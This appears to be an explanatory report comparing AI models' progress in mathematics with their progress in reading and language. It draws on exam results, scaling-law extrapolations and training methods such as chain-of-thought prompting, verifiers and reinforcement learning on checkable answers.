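| AP Statistics | 3 (40th–63rd) | 5 (85th–100th) | 5 (85th–100th) |

On the SAT, math trailed reading and writing by 17 percentiles for GPT-3.5 and by only four for GPT-4. On the GRE, the gap between the math and verbal sections fell from 38 percentiles to 19. Most of the GRE improvement depended on images, because GPT-4 without them still had a gap of 34. Some of that difference may be chance, because the version with images also scored four points higher on the verbal section, which has few images.

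The GRE shows why percentiles are better than raw scores for this comparison. A verbal score of 154 and a quantitative score of 157 are at almost the same percentile, because people tend to score higher on the quantitative part. GPT-3.5's raw scores were only seven points apart, which makes its weakness in math look much smaller than it was.

AP exams show the opposite pattern. GPT-3.5 got the lowest possible grade in calculus and a 2 in both English exams. GPT-4 rose to a 4 in calculus but stayed at 2 in English, so its math grade went from below its English grades to above them. The 4 is also more impressive than its percentile suggests, since students who choose AP Calculus BC are usually good at math. The AP English exams depend heavily on essays, while the SAT and GRE verbal sections are multiple choice. GPT-4 also didn't improve on GPT-3.5 in the GRE's writing section, where both scored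 4 out of 6. GPT-4 was therefore near the top in reading while its essays were still mediocre by exam standards, and whether math had caught up with language depended on whether we count reading or writing.

Scores in competition mathematics were more erratic. On the AMC 12, a contest for high-school students, GPT-3.5 scored 30 out of 150 and GPT-4 scored 60. On the easier AMC 10, the score fell from 36 with GPT-3.5 to 30 with GPT-4.

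### Images, calculators and practice tests

GPT-4 did much worse on PISA math than on SAT math, although it had little trouble with school math problems stated in words. OpenAI reports that it solved 92.0% of the grade-school problems in GSM8K, compared with 57.1% for GPT-3.5. The comparison favors GPT-4, which had seen part of GSM8K's training set and wrote out its steps, but a model that solves most such problems should score above 40% on PISA unless something else interferes.

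Pictures are the most likely obstacle. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) uses questions from the 2009 PISA survey that don't require an image. Only 12 math questions qualified, compared with 32 in reading and 20 in science. Testers of a text-only model have to decide how to handle the picture questions, and each option affects the gap between math and reading. If they count those questions as failures, math scores fall the most. A model that solves 60% of the text questions would score 40% overall if a third of the test required pictures. If they leave the picture questions out, the students' average no longer refers to the same test. If they describe a graph in words, they do part of the work of reading it for the model.

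*The Invalsi Benchmarks* (2024) tested models on questions from Italy's national school tests. Most models beat students on multiple-choice questions about Italian, but only one, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, beat them in math. The students' averages include questions with images that the models didn't receive, so the comparison is approximate. It still suggests that math trailed language in many smaller models in 2024, after the leading ones had nearly closed that gap on the SAT.

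Calculators matter less, although PISA and the GRE let people use one and a language model without tools has to produce every sum as text. Early models made mistakes on long additions like those in Singh and Strouse's test, but most exam questions involve much smaller numbers, so the lack of a calculator probably lowered their scores by a few points. The difference becomes a bigger problem across a long series of models, because many newer chatbots can run code.

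Exam questions in the training data could inflate both math and verbal scores. OpenAI took its exams from publicly available material and found 7% of the SAT math questions, 25% of the GRE verbal questions and 35% of the GRE quantitative questions in GPT-4's training data. It rescored each exam without those questions and reported the lower of the two results. Since the overlap was larger for GRE quantitative than for GRE verbal, any remaining benefit probably made the gap between math and verbal scores look too small.

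*Brain in a Vat* (2023) suggests that GPT-4's exam results may come from cramming rather than an ability to reason. The evidence it cites is that GPT-4 solved only about 20% of the math problems from JEE Advanced, the entrance exam for India's leading engineering institutes. But JEE Advanced is far harder than the SAT, so a student who earned 700 in SAT math without cramming could also do badly on it.

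A newly written exam is a better check for memorization. *Have LLMs Advanced Enough?* (2023) gave GPT-4 the 2023 JEE Advanced exam, which came out that June, after GPT-4's release. The researchers dropped 37 questions with images and kept 65. GPT-4 earned 49 of 229 marks, or 21%. Assuming it would have done equally well on the dropped questions, they projected 77 marks out of 360, which would place it between the 80th and 90th percentiles of applicants. Memorization can't explain that result, although the projection is generous because GPT-4 might not have understood the images.

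### The ceiling on admission tests

By the summer of 2024, leading models scored so close to the maximum in both math and verbal that the SAT and GRE were no longer very useful for measuring the gap between the two subjects. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that GPT-4o, OpenAI's successor to GPT-4, answered 95.5% of SAT math questions correctly on eight exams from an official study guide, compared with 77.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 95.8% and the largest Llama 3 model 94.9%. The differences among these three newer models are well within the margin of error of about two points. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also scored 167 out of 170 on GRE verbal, slightly below GPT-4's 169 from the year before.

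Another comparison from that July can't show whether GPT-4o had improved on GPT-4, because it measures the two models differently. *Putting GPT-4o to the Sword* (2024) lists a drop in SAT math from 87.50% for GPT-4 to 87.04% for GPT-4o, and a rise in reading and writing from 88.75% to 90.91%. The GPT-4 percentages are its SAT scores of 700 and 710 divided by 800, while GPT-4o's are the shares of questions it answered correctly (47 out of 54 in math). SAT scores start at 200, so dividing by 800 would give even the lowest possible result 25%.

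The SAT itself has also changed. *GPT takes the SAT* (2024) tested the same model, GPT-4, on math sections from different years, starting in 2008. The model did better on the newer ones, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the exam had become easier. Testing an old model on an old SAT and a new model on a recent one would therefore exaggerate progress in math.

### o1, subject by subject

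OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) compares the reasoning model o1 with GPT-4o on two harder tests: the AIME, a qualifying exam for the USA Mathematical Olympiad, and GPQA, a set of science questions that require expert knowledge. The table gives accuracy on a single attempt, and its last column shows how much the odds of a right answer grew.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 | Growth in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
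| AIME 2024 | 9.3% | 74.4% | 28-fold |
| MATH | 60.3% | 94.8% | 12-fold |
| GPQA physics | 59.5% | 92.8% | 8.8-fold |
| GPQA chemistry | 40.2% | 64.7% | 2.7-fold |
| GPQA biology | 61.6% | 69.2% | 1.4-fold |
| MMLU | 88.0% | 90.8% | 1.3-fold |

The gains were largest in mathematics and physics, and smallest in biology and on MMLU's broad mix of subjects. Room for improvement doesn't explain the pattern, because GPT-4o started at about 60% in biology, physics and MATH alike. (OpenAI's text gives GPT-4o 12% on the AIME instead of 9.3%, which makes no difference to the ranking.)

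If we use MMLU for language and MATH for math, GPT-4o scored 27.7 points higher in language, while o1 scored 4.0 points higher in math. In log-odds, language's lead went from 1.57 to −0.61. MMLU is an imperfect stand-in for language, and GPT-4o's score left little room for improvement. The early version of o1 scored higher on it than the finished one, 92.3% against 90.8%. But o1's limited progress in language also appeared in a test without a ceiling. When OpenAI asked people to choose between anonymous answers, they strongly favored the early version over GPT-4o in math, coding and data analysis, but did not prefer it on some natural-language tasks.

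OpenAI said it used the AIME because the best models did so well on MATH and GSM8K that these benchmarks no longer distinguished between them. The AIME has no reading part, so the move to harder mathematics lost the main advantage of an exam battery, which is that it tests both mathematics and reading.

### Back to PISA, with the pictures

In *PISA-Bench*, Haller, Barth and colleagues (2025) again used the PISA school test, this time with models that can process images. They collected 122 questions from 2012 and earlier and kept only those with an image. They also used the questions with a known difficulty to estimate each model's score on the PISA scale, on which a typical student scores about 500 and two thirds of students score between 400 and 600.

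Tested in English, GPT-4o scored 800 in reading and 576 in math. American students averaged 504 and 465 in 2022, so GPT-4o led them by 296 points in reading but only 111 in math. Its lead in reading could have been larger, since 800 was the highest score the method allowed. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, also scored 800 in reading and scored 632 in math.

These numbers are rough. Haller and colleagues had difficulty ratings for only some of the questions, and the next reading score below 800 in English was 718, so one wrong answer probably lowered the score by about 80 points. They also write that the models did worse than students in mathematics, but their table supports this only for weaker models. GPT-4o scored above the 2022 average of all six countries they list.

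The table and the OECD's runs together give a rough estimate of how far math lagged behind reading. GPT-3.5, which the OECD dates to March 2022, scored above the student average in reading. A year later, GPT-4 was still below the student average in math, and GPT-4o, from May 2024, was above it. If the two sets of questions are comparable, AI models reached the level of an average 15-year-old in math at least a year after they did in reading, and by mid-2024 at the latest.

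Geometry remained the main weakness. GPT-4o made far fewer mistakes than a small open model on quantities and graphs, but not on questions about space and shape, such as counting the dice in a stack seen from above. Error rates on such questions ranged from 50% to 79% across languages. To check whether models had memorized the questions, the researchers removed the images. The average accuracy of one small model fell from 60.0% to 34.8%, which suggests it wasn't relying mainly on memory. They didn't report the same check for GPT-4o, which may have seen more of the old PISA material.

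By June 2025, the OECD took it as known that ChatGPT could outperform most students on tests like PISA, and had moved on to its broader capability indicators. School exams can still reveal particular weaknesses, such as geometry, but when a model's total scores are near the maximum in both subjects, they give almost no indication of which subject it is better at.

The student scores used for comparison are also changing. In September 2026, the OECD (2026) reported the lowest average PISA scores on record in both mathematics and reading. The reading average across its member countries had fallen by 28 points since 2015, or about a year and a half of learning. An unchanged model therefore rises relative to students. GPT-4o's math score was 111 points above the average for American students in 2022 and would have been 95 points above the 2012 average.

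## How accuracy rose with model size

Around 2020, developers improved language models mainly by making them bigger. A model's size is its number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and the largest version of GPT-3 had 175 billion. Researchers gave the same tests to models of different sizes to see which skills improved with size. Reading and general knowledge improved quickly but competition mathematics barely improved, so many researchers expected mathematics to stay far behind. The best-known projection, from 2021, was that a model would need 10^35 parameters to score 40% on MATH, but a far smaller model scored 50% the next year.

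### GPT-3's arithmetic

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports results on ten kinds of arithmetic, with 2,000 random problems of each kind. The prompt included some solved examples, and only an exactly correct answer counted.

| Task | 13 billion parameters | 175 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | about 50% | 100% |
| Two-digit subtraction | about 50% | 98.9% |
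| Three-digit addition | under 10% | 80.2% |
| Three-digit subtraction | under 10% | 94.2% |
| Four-digit addition and subtraction | under 10% | 25–26% |
| Five-digit addition and subtraction | under 10% | 9–10% |
| Two-digit multiplication | under 10% | 29.2% |
| Two operations on one-digit numbers | under 10% | 21.3% |

Accuracy fell steeply as the numbers got longer. The model also did badly on problems like 9 × (7 + 5), which use only small numbers but take two steps. Few of its right answers could have come from memory, because a search of the training data found only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit additions and two of the 2,000 subtractions. The model made mistakes such as forgetting to carry a one, which suggests it was calculating.

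Writing ability depended much less on size. The 13-billion-parameter model got half of its two-digit sums wrong, but its short news articles were almost as hard to tell from human writing as the largest model's. People could tell the difference 55% of the time for the smaller model and 52% for the largest, when guessing would give 50%.

The sudden jump in arithmetic between the two sizes comes partly from how answers are scored. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) found that the probability GPT-3 models gave to the correct answer rose smoothly with size, both in arithmetic and on a question about the first and second US presidents. But an exact answer requires every digit to be right, so the chance of a mistake grows with the number of digits, as it does with the number of steps in a long problem. If the errors are independent, raising accuracy per digit from 60%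 to 95% raises accuracy on five-digit answers from 8% to 77%. Accuracy can stay near zero for a long time while a model is improving, so a flat line on an accuracy chart is weak evidence that size isn't helping.

Later models could also do simple arithmetic without being large. In *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 got 100% on simple addition and subtraction without any fine-tuning (extra training for a particular task) on arithmetic. It is smaller than the version of GPT-3 that got half of its two-digit sums wrong.

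### Knowledge, reading and mathematics

On MMLU, the three smaller versions of GPT-3 were guessing, so nearly all of the visible progress came in the step from 13 billion to 175 billion parameters. Hendrycks and colleagues broke the scores down by discipline:

| Subjects | 13 billion | 175 billion | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social sciences | 25.6% | 50.4% | 24.8 |
| Other (including medicine and business) | 26.5% | 48.8% | 22.3 |
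| Humanities | 27.1% | 40.8% | 13.7 |
| Science, technology, engineering and mathematics | 24.3% | 36.7% | 12.4 |

The technical subjects gained the least, and scores varied more between individual subjects than between subject groups. The largest model scored 69% on US foreign policy and 47.4% on college medicine, but was close to guessing on elementary mathematics. It also did poorly on professional law and on judging moral scenarios, so the humanities gained barely more than the technical subjects.

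Hendrycks and colleagues doubted that size alone would be enough for MMLU as a whole. By estimates at the time, a model ten times larger needed about five times as much training text, and people have written relatively little about specialized subjects. In their results, extra training on other question sets offered a way around this problem. UnifiedQA, which had such training and 11 billion parameters, scored 48.9% on MMLU, five points more than GPT-3, which was sixteen times its size.

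DeepMind's *Scaling Language Models* (2021) made a better-controlled comparison of six models, ranging from 44 million parameters to 280 billion in the largest, Gopher. DeepMind trained them all on the same number of tokens from the same collection of text, so differences between their scores came mainly from size and the computation that goes with it. Gopher scored more than 25% higher than the best smaller model on 79 of 152 tasks. The gains were large in medicine, the humanities and the social sciences, and much smaller in mathematics and logical reasoning. Gopher did worse than a smaller model in abstract algebra and high-school mathematics. DeepMind concluded that scale alone was unlikely to bring breakthroughs in some kinds of mathematical and logical reasoning.

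The two declines are weaker evidence than they appear because some MMLU subjects have only about 100 test questions. On a test that short, a model guessing among four options will often score four points above or below 25%. Gopher's score was also compared with the highest score from five smaller models, which would average about 30% if all five were guessing.

Gopher improved most in reading, a gain that could hardly have been predicted from the smaller models' scores. On a set of high-school reading exams, accuracy rose from 27.2% at 417 million parameters to 30.6% at 7.1 billion, or about 2.8 points for each tenfold increase in size. At that rate, a model with 280 billion parameters would score about 35%. Gopher, which is that size, scored 71.6%, slightly above the 69.4% scored by people recruited online.

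Size didn't fully explain the reading result either. Megatron-Turing, which had 530 billion parameters and different training data, scored 47.9% on the same exams. A system built from a 223-million-parameter model and trained on questions of this type scored 90.5%.

### The road to 10^35 parameters

In the MATH paper, Hendrycks and colleagues estimated how large a model would have to be to do well on competition problems. They assumed that accuracy rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of parameters N:

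accuracy = a + b × log10(N)

Here b is the number of points gained from each tenfold increase in size. Their four GPT-2 models, which had all practiced on a large set of mathematics exercises first, scored as follows:

| Parameters | log10(N) | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | 8.00 | 5.4% |
| 0.3 billion | 8.48 | 6.2% |
| 0.7 billion | 8.85 | 6.4% |
| 1.5 billion | 9.18 | 6.9% |

A line through the first and last rows reproduces their estimate. Accuracy rose by 1.5 points while log10(N) rose by 1.18, so b is about 1.3 points per tenfold increase in parameters. Getting from 6.9% to 40% takes another 33.1 points, or about 26 more tenfold increases. Adding 26 to 9.18 gives about 35, so the model would need about 10^35 parameters, more than half a trillion trillion times as many as GPT-3.

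The estimate is extremely sensitive to small changes in the scores. If the largest GPT-2 had solved 25 more of the test's 5,000 problems, a gain of half a percentage point, the same calculation would give about 10^28 parameters. If it had solved 25 fewer, the result would be about 10^49. A difference of 25 problems could easily arise by chance. The scores were good evidence that accuracy rose very slowly with size, but they were too imprecise to estimate the size needed for 40% accuracy to within even a factor of a billion.

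The choice of scale matters just as much. If we assume that the log-odds of a right answer, rather than accuracy itself, rise in a straight line, the same two scores put 40% accuracy at about 10^19 parameters instead of 10^35. This is still tens of millions of times the size of GPT-3. Log-odds are the more natural choice here because accuracy usually follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at the bottom, where all of these models were.

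The same paper projected that, if trends continued, larger models would soon reach human level on LogiQA, a language test made up of logic puzzles. The contrast between this projection and the one for mathematics made mathematics look like a special case.

Cobbe and colleagues made a similar estimate for grade-school problems. They trained GPT-3 models of several sizes on GSM8K's practice problems and extended a straight line through the scores against log size. The line reached 80% accuracy at 10^16 parameters, about 57,000 times the size of GPT-3. Their 6-billion-parameter model scored 20.6%, so the estimate implies a gain of about 9.5 points for each tenfold increase in size, about seven times the gain on MATH. They thought the largest GPT-3 would need at least 100 times as much training data to reach the same accuracy. They called the extrapolation naive and used it to argue for a different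 approach.

They trained a second model, a verifier, to check answers. First they trained a model to write solutions and had it write 100 for each practice problem. They labeled each solution right or wrong by its final number and trained the verifier to predict the label. In the test, the first model wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and the verifier picked the one it rated highest. This improved accuracy about as much as a 30-fold increase in model size, roughly the difference between the 6-billion-parameter and 175-billion-parameter models.

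The verifier method uses less computation in training but more on each answer, because writing 100 solutions with a 6-billion-parameter model takes more computation than writing one with a 175-billion-parameter model. The verifier didn't help when there were few training problems. With more than 400 solutions to choose from, accuracy began to fall because the search found wrong solutions that the verifier rated highly. Even so, the method showed in 2021 that a change of technique could replace a very large increase in model size.

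### Understanding a problem and solving it

A math word problem tests both language and mathematics, so a wrong answer could come from a failure in either. Wu, Hui and colleagues (2023) separated the two in *CONIC10K*. They collected 10,861 Chinese high-school problems about ellipses and other conic sections, and annotators rewrote each one in a formal notation that lists its objects, conditions and question. They trained models either to translate problems into the notation, which tests understanding, or to answer them. The table compares the smallest and largest model in each of three families.

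| Model family | Parameters | Translating | Solving | Growth in odds, translating | Growth in odds, solving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mT0 | 0.6 to 3.7 billion | 77.2% to 84.6% | 13.0% to 12.5% | 1.6-fold | none |
| mT5 | 0.6 to 3.7 billion | 66.3% to 82.6% | 7.2% to 14.8% | 2.4-fold | 2.2-fold |
| Bloomz | 1.7 to 7.1 billion | 62.7% to 71.3% | 6.3% to 15.4% | 1.5-fold | 2.7-fold |

The largest mT0 model could state five out of six problems in exact formal terms but solve only one in eight, so the obstacle was the mathematics. Always answering "2" would have solved 4.5% of the problems.

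The effect of size is less clear. Wu and colleagues write that larger models were reliably better at translating the problems but not at solving them, and this was true of the mT0 models. The other two families got better at both with size, and in Bloomz the odds of solving a problem grew faster than the odds of translating it. These models were also at a disadvantage in solving, because the prompt asked them directly for the answer to problems that take about four steps on average. GPT-4, which wrote out its reasoning but had no training on these problems, solved 15.5% in Chinese and 26.0% in English translation. Human experts solved 57.5% with three minutes per problem.

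### Why the extrapolations failed

The trend line for MATH implied that a model would need about 10^43 parameters to score 50%. The best score reached 50% in mid-2022, about 15 months after the MATH paper came out. GPT-4 passed 80% on GSM8K in March 2023, 17 months after Cobbe and colleagues' estimate.

A line fitted to accuracy against model size describes how accuracy changes when only size changes. The constants a and b depend on the training data and the way the model answers, and researchers changed both the data and the answering method within 18 months.

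The MATH paper already contained evidence of how much training data mattered. Hendrycks and colleagues had assembled over 5 million exercises with answers, some from Khan Academy and most generated by software. A GPT-2 with 0.1 billion parameters that was trained on them did about as well on MATH as a GPT-3 with 13 billion that was not, so the exercises had about the same effect as a 130-fold increase in size. Adding questions from a mathematics forum, however, slightly lowered the score.

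The effect of the answering method was harder to judge at the time because early results conflicted. On GSM8K, writing out the steps quadrupled the accuracy of a 6-billion-parameter model. On MATH, it lowered the accuracy of the largest GPT-2 from 6.9% to 5.3%. Hendrycks and colleagues suspected that early mistakes were causing errors in the rest of the solution, and expected written steps to help once models were more reliable. Written steps did later help, but a trend line fitted to the scores of models that answered immediately couldn't include that gain.

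*TinyGSM* (2023) shows how far new data and methods could reduce the model size needed. A model with 1.3 billion parameters, paired with a verifier of the same size, scored 81.5% on GSM8K. Together they have nearly four million times fewer parameters than the 10^16 that the 2021 line implied. The small model still learned from problems and solutions written by the much larger GPT-3.5, and it wrote its own solutions as computer programs. This training raised its score from 44.6% to 68.2% before the verifier was added.

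Training a model of fixed size on more ordinary text also raises its math scores. *ZGCM-1* (2026) tracks one model through 54 stages of its initial training, from 0.04 trillion to 4.19 trillion tokens. The model's average score on GSM8K rose from 11.5% in the early stages to 59.1% in the late ones. On HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, its average rose from 24.6% to 57.2%.

Large models may also have had more mathematical ability than their scores showed. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that further training on 1,000 examples raised a model's reasoning to the level of OpenAI's o1-preview. It argues that 1,000 examples are too few to teach reasoning, so the ability must have come from the original training, which included proofs and code. If so, the early tests partly measured whether a model had learned to use written steps. This is an inference from how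 little training was needed, and it may not apply to the much weaker models of 2021.

The 2021 papers made narrower claims than their headline numbers suggest. Hendrycks and colleagues added the condition "if trends continue" and called for new algorithms, and DeepMind wrote only about scale. Both were right that making the same models bigger was a poor way to improve their mathematics. Reading this as a forecast that mathematics would improve slowly was a mistake, because that forecast also depends on new methods being slow to arrive.

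### What a given amount of computation can buy

If methods were holding mathematics back, the best math score attainable with a fixed amount of training computation should rise over time as methods improve. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, tested this with about 7,000 models from 2022 to 2026, most of them openly available. For each benchmark, they estimated the score that only 2% of models with a given amount of initial training computation exceed. They left out the very best scores because a single model may have scored well by luck or by training on the test. As computation grows, this estimated score follows an S-shaped curve.

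They fitted the curve to models from one period, mostly a single quarter between mid-2024 and March 2025, and checked it against models from the next. If the limit hasn't moved, about 2% of the newer models should exceed it. The table gives the estimated limit for models trained with 10^24 arithmetic operations.

| Benchmark | Limit at 10^24 operations | Change between periods |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level only | 53.9% | rose |
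| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 82.8% | rose somewhat |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 70.0% | stable |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 56.3% | stable |
| MuSR (reasoning about long stories) | 53.5% | stable |
| GPQA (expert-level science) | 42.4% | stable |

"Stable" means that the share of newer models below the old limit stayed within two percentage points of the expected 98%. Those periods cover less than a year, but the old limits also held on most benchmarks over a longer period, when Zhang and colleagues tested another 2,400 models released up to March 2026. The main exceptions were again on MATH.

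Over the full span of the data, the estimated limit on accuracy for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge, and from 3% to 94% on the hardest MATH problems. The odds of a right answer rose by a factor of about six on MMLU-Pro and about 500 on MATH. Part of the rise came from additional computation, because developers can train a model of the same size on much more text. Training after the initial phase was also important. Models with only the initial training were already close to the limit on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH.

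Model size came to matter more for mathematics. In the fitted model, the effect of size on the log-odds of solving a hard MATH problem tripled over the period, from 0.25 to 0.76 per unit of log size, and ended larger than the effect on MMLU-Pro (0.47). The 2021 papers had measured the effect of size before models could benefit much from it.

Developers can also use more computation on each answer, as Cobbe and colleagues did with their 100 solutions. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) finds that accuracy on GSM8K and a sample of MATH levels off below 10^16 operations per question. Accuracy on the AIME and GPQA keeps rising well beyond that, until the model reaches problems it can't solve with an answer of any length. Training computation is therefore an increasingly poor guide to a model's mathematical ability. Zhang and colleagues found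 no relation between leading commercial models' training computation and their scores on the hardest MATH problems, though GPQA scores still rose clearly with training computation.

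## Training methods that raised math scores

In 2021 the best published score on MATH was 6.9%. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model of the same name solved 97.3% of a 500-problem sample from that benchmark. Much of the rise came from new methods of training and answering, the most powerful of which need a program that can tell right answers from wrong ones. Such programs are easy to write for mathematics but hard for most language tasks, which is the main argument for expecting the gap between AI's mathematical ability and its accuracy in language to close.

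### Writing out the steps

A chain of thought is the series of steps a model writes before its final answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) got models to write one without further training. They put eight solved word problems in the prompt and varied only whether the solutions gave just the answer or worked through the problem in ordinary sentences. One test question asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the prompt gave just the answers, but when the prompt included worked solutions, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct.

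Prompting PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, to write out its steps raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 17.9% to 56.9%. A version of GPT-3 improved from 15.6% to 46.9%. Accuracy on problems that take only one or two steps improved little, partly because PaLM already solved most of them. Small models got worse. An 8-billion-parameter version of LaMDA, another Google model, fell from 3.2% to 1.6% because the steps it wrote were fluent but illogical. Hendrycks and colleagues had found a similar drop when GPT-2 wrote out its steps on MATH.

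Wei and colleagues also tested why the steps help, using the largest LaMDA. Writing a row of dots instead of steps worked no better than giving the answer alone, so the extra computation was not enough by itself. Writing the steps after the answer didn't help either. Writing only an equation helped on easy problems but not much on GSM8K, where the hard part is turning the sentences into an equation. Of 50 wrong LaMDA solutions, 54% contained major errors of understanding or coherence, and giving PaLM a calculator added only 1.7 points. Much of the early gain in math scores therefore came from models getting better at working through a description in words.

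Chain-of-thought prompting improved GPT-3's scores on every set of math word problems that Wei and colleagues tested, but not on two sets of commonsense questions.

### Mathematical text and majority voting

In 2022, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, introduced Minerva, the Google model behind that summer's jump on MATH. They took PaLM and continued its training on web pages and research papers with mathematical content, 38.5 billion tokens in all, plus a little ordinary text. Their software removed the web formatting from these pages but kept the formulas intact. They gave Minerva no special training on MATH problems. These are the results for the models with 540 billion parameters:

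| Test | PaLM | Minerva, one answer | Minerva, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |
| GSM8K | 56.5% | 58.8% | 78.5% |
| MMLU, science and math subjects | 58.7% | 63.9% | 75.0% |

The extra text nearly quadrupled accuracy on MATH but barely changed accuracy on GSM8K, probably because ordinary web pages already contain most of the notation and technique that grade-school problems need. On MATH, a Minerva model with 8 billion parameters scored 14.1%, while a PaLM model more than 60 times as large, trained without the extra text, scored 8.8%.

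Majority voting means sampling many solutions to a problem and taking the most common final answer. It works because mistakes vary, so wrong solutions tend to reach different answers while correct ones agree. The largest Minerva model generated 64 solutions to each MATH problem. Voting accounted for nearly two fifths of the rise in the record MATH score from 6.9% to 50.3%, and a better model accounted for the rest. More solutions would have added little, since 64 already gave 97% of the accuracy that voting could reach on MATH. Voting requires short final answers that can be counted, so it can't choose between proofs.

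### Rewarding correct steps

A verifier like the one Cobbe and colleagues built is trained only on whether a solution's final answer was right. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), an OpenAI team trained a verifier on the individual steps. People labeled about 800,000 steps from 75,000 solutions to MATH problems as good, bad or unclear. The verifier estimated the probability that each step of a new solution was correct and multiplied these probabilities to score the whole solution. Ten steps at 0.99 each give a score of 0.90, but if one step drops to 0.2, the score falls to 0.18.

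A version of GPT-4 wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each problem, and the verifier picked the one with the highest score. This system solved 78.2% of 500 problems from the MATH test set. The evaluation left out the other 4,500 because some of the labeled solutions were for those problems. Lightman and colleagues did not train the GPT-4 model to solve problems better, so the gain came from choosing well among its attempts.

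"Let's Verify Step by Step" also reports results on 234 questions from recent science and math exams that GPT-4 could not have seen in pretraining. Choosing among 100 solutions per question, a verifier trained on step labels got 72.9% right, compared with 63.8% for a verifier trained on final answers and 61.3% for majority voting. On the AMC contest questions, the scores were 53.2%, 49.1% and 32.8%, respectively. The advantage of step labels may depend on difficulty, since an earlier comparison on grade-school problems found similar accuracy with both kinds of verifier.

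*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates the benefit of labeling each step of a solution, rather than only the final answer, at about 8%, and notes that the step labels took a lot of labor. Researchers soon found a way to produce them automatically, which *Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs by Stepwise Correction* (2024) describes. A program has the model continue from a given step many times and counts how often it reaches the right answer. If it rarely does, the step is probably wrong.

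### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem, a program grades the attempt, and training adjusts the model to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. OpenAI's o1 combined reinforcement learning with long chains of thought in 2024, and DeepSeek published a detailed description of its training method in January 2025.

DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero, a version that learned from questions and their answers without worked solutions. A problem from the labeling work by Lightman and colleagues can illustrate one training cycle. The task is to find the numerator of a fraction that equals 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator. If the numerator is x, then x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, so 5x = 6x − 14 and x = 14. The attempts below are invented, but they follow DeepSeek's procedure.

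1. The model writes 16 solutions. Four arrive at 14. Seven multiply out 2(3x − 7) incorrectly as 6x − 7 and arrive at 7. Five misread the denominator as 7 − 3x and arrive at 14/11.
2. A program compares each final answer with 14 and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A further reward for the correct layout is the same for all 16 here, so it makes no difference.
3. Each solution gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so a right solution gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73 and a wrong one gets −0.58.
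4. Training adjusts the model's parameters so that the tokens in solutions with a positive advantage become more likely and those in the others less likely. The procedure limits how far the probabilities can move in one update and penalizes drifting too far from an earlier version of the model.
5. The updated model attempts new problems, and the cycle repeats. Each of DeepSeek's updates used 32 questions, or 512 solutions.

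Majority voting would have returned 7, the most common answer, while reinforcement learning makes the correct answer, 14, more likely even though only a quarter of the attempts reached it. If just one of the 16 attempts had been right, its advantage would have been 3.87, so training strongly reinforces a rare success. If all 16 had been right or all wrong, every reward would have equaled the mean and the problem would have had no effect on the model. Training therefore needs problems that the model solves sometimes but not always.

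During 10,400 training updates, the accuracy of DeepSeek's R1-Zero on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on a single attempt, and voting among 16 attempts raised it to 86.7%. Its solutions also grew much longer. Although DeepSeek rewarded only correct answers and proper formatting, the model began to check its work and try alternative approaches, writing "wait" far more often before doing so. However, DeepSeek says the starting model had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, as well as web pages containing answers written by OpenAI's models.

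### Proof checkers

Proof-checking software can grade proofs, which an answer check can't do. A system such as Lean accepts a proof written in its formal language only if every step follows from the rules of logic. A developer can use the same training cycle as before, rewarding the model when the checker accepts its proof. When o1 appeared, Jason Rute said in van Doorn's forum thread *OpenAI "Learning to Reason with LLMs"* (2024) that its approach closely resembled what already worked for formal theorem proving, namely search while answering and self-improvement through reinforcement learning.

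Formal checking rules out right answers with wrong reasoning. But someone first has to state the theorem in the formal language, and a model that correctly proves a badly translated statement still gets the full reward. At first, the model also finds few accepted proofs of hard theorems, and when all 16 attempts in a group fail, the group contributes nothing to training.

*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes models trained to find counterexamples, which are often simpler to check than proofs. Each theorem had its own checking program. Reinforcement learning doubled accuracy in real analysis from 23% to 46%, even though that field supplied only 6.7% of the training problems. Two versions trained this way also scored about 65% on 500 MATH problems, higher than the starting model, although their training data included no MATH problems. Practice with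 a formal check can therefore improve performance on ordinary problems with numerical answers.

### Right once in 256 tries

In *Common 7B Language Models Already Possess Strong Math Capabilities*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, on 7,500 practice problems and had it write 256 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems. At least one solution was right for 72.0% of the problems, but the model solved only 7.9% on the first try. On GSM8K, the figures were 97.7% and 49.5%.

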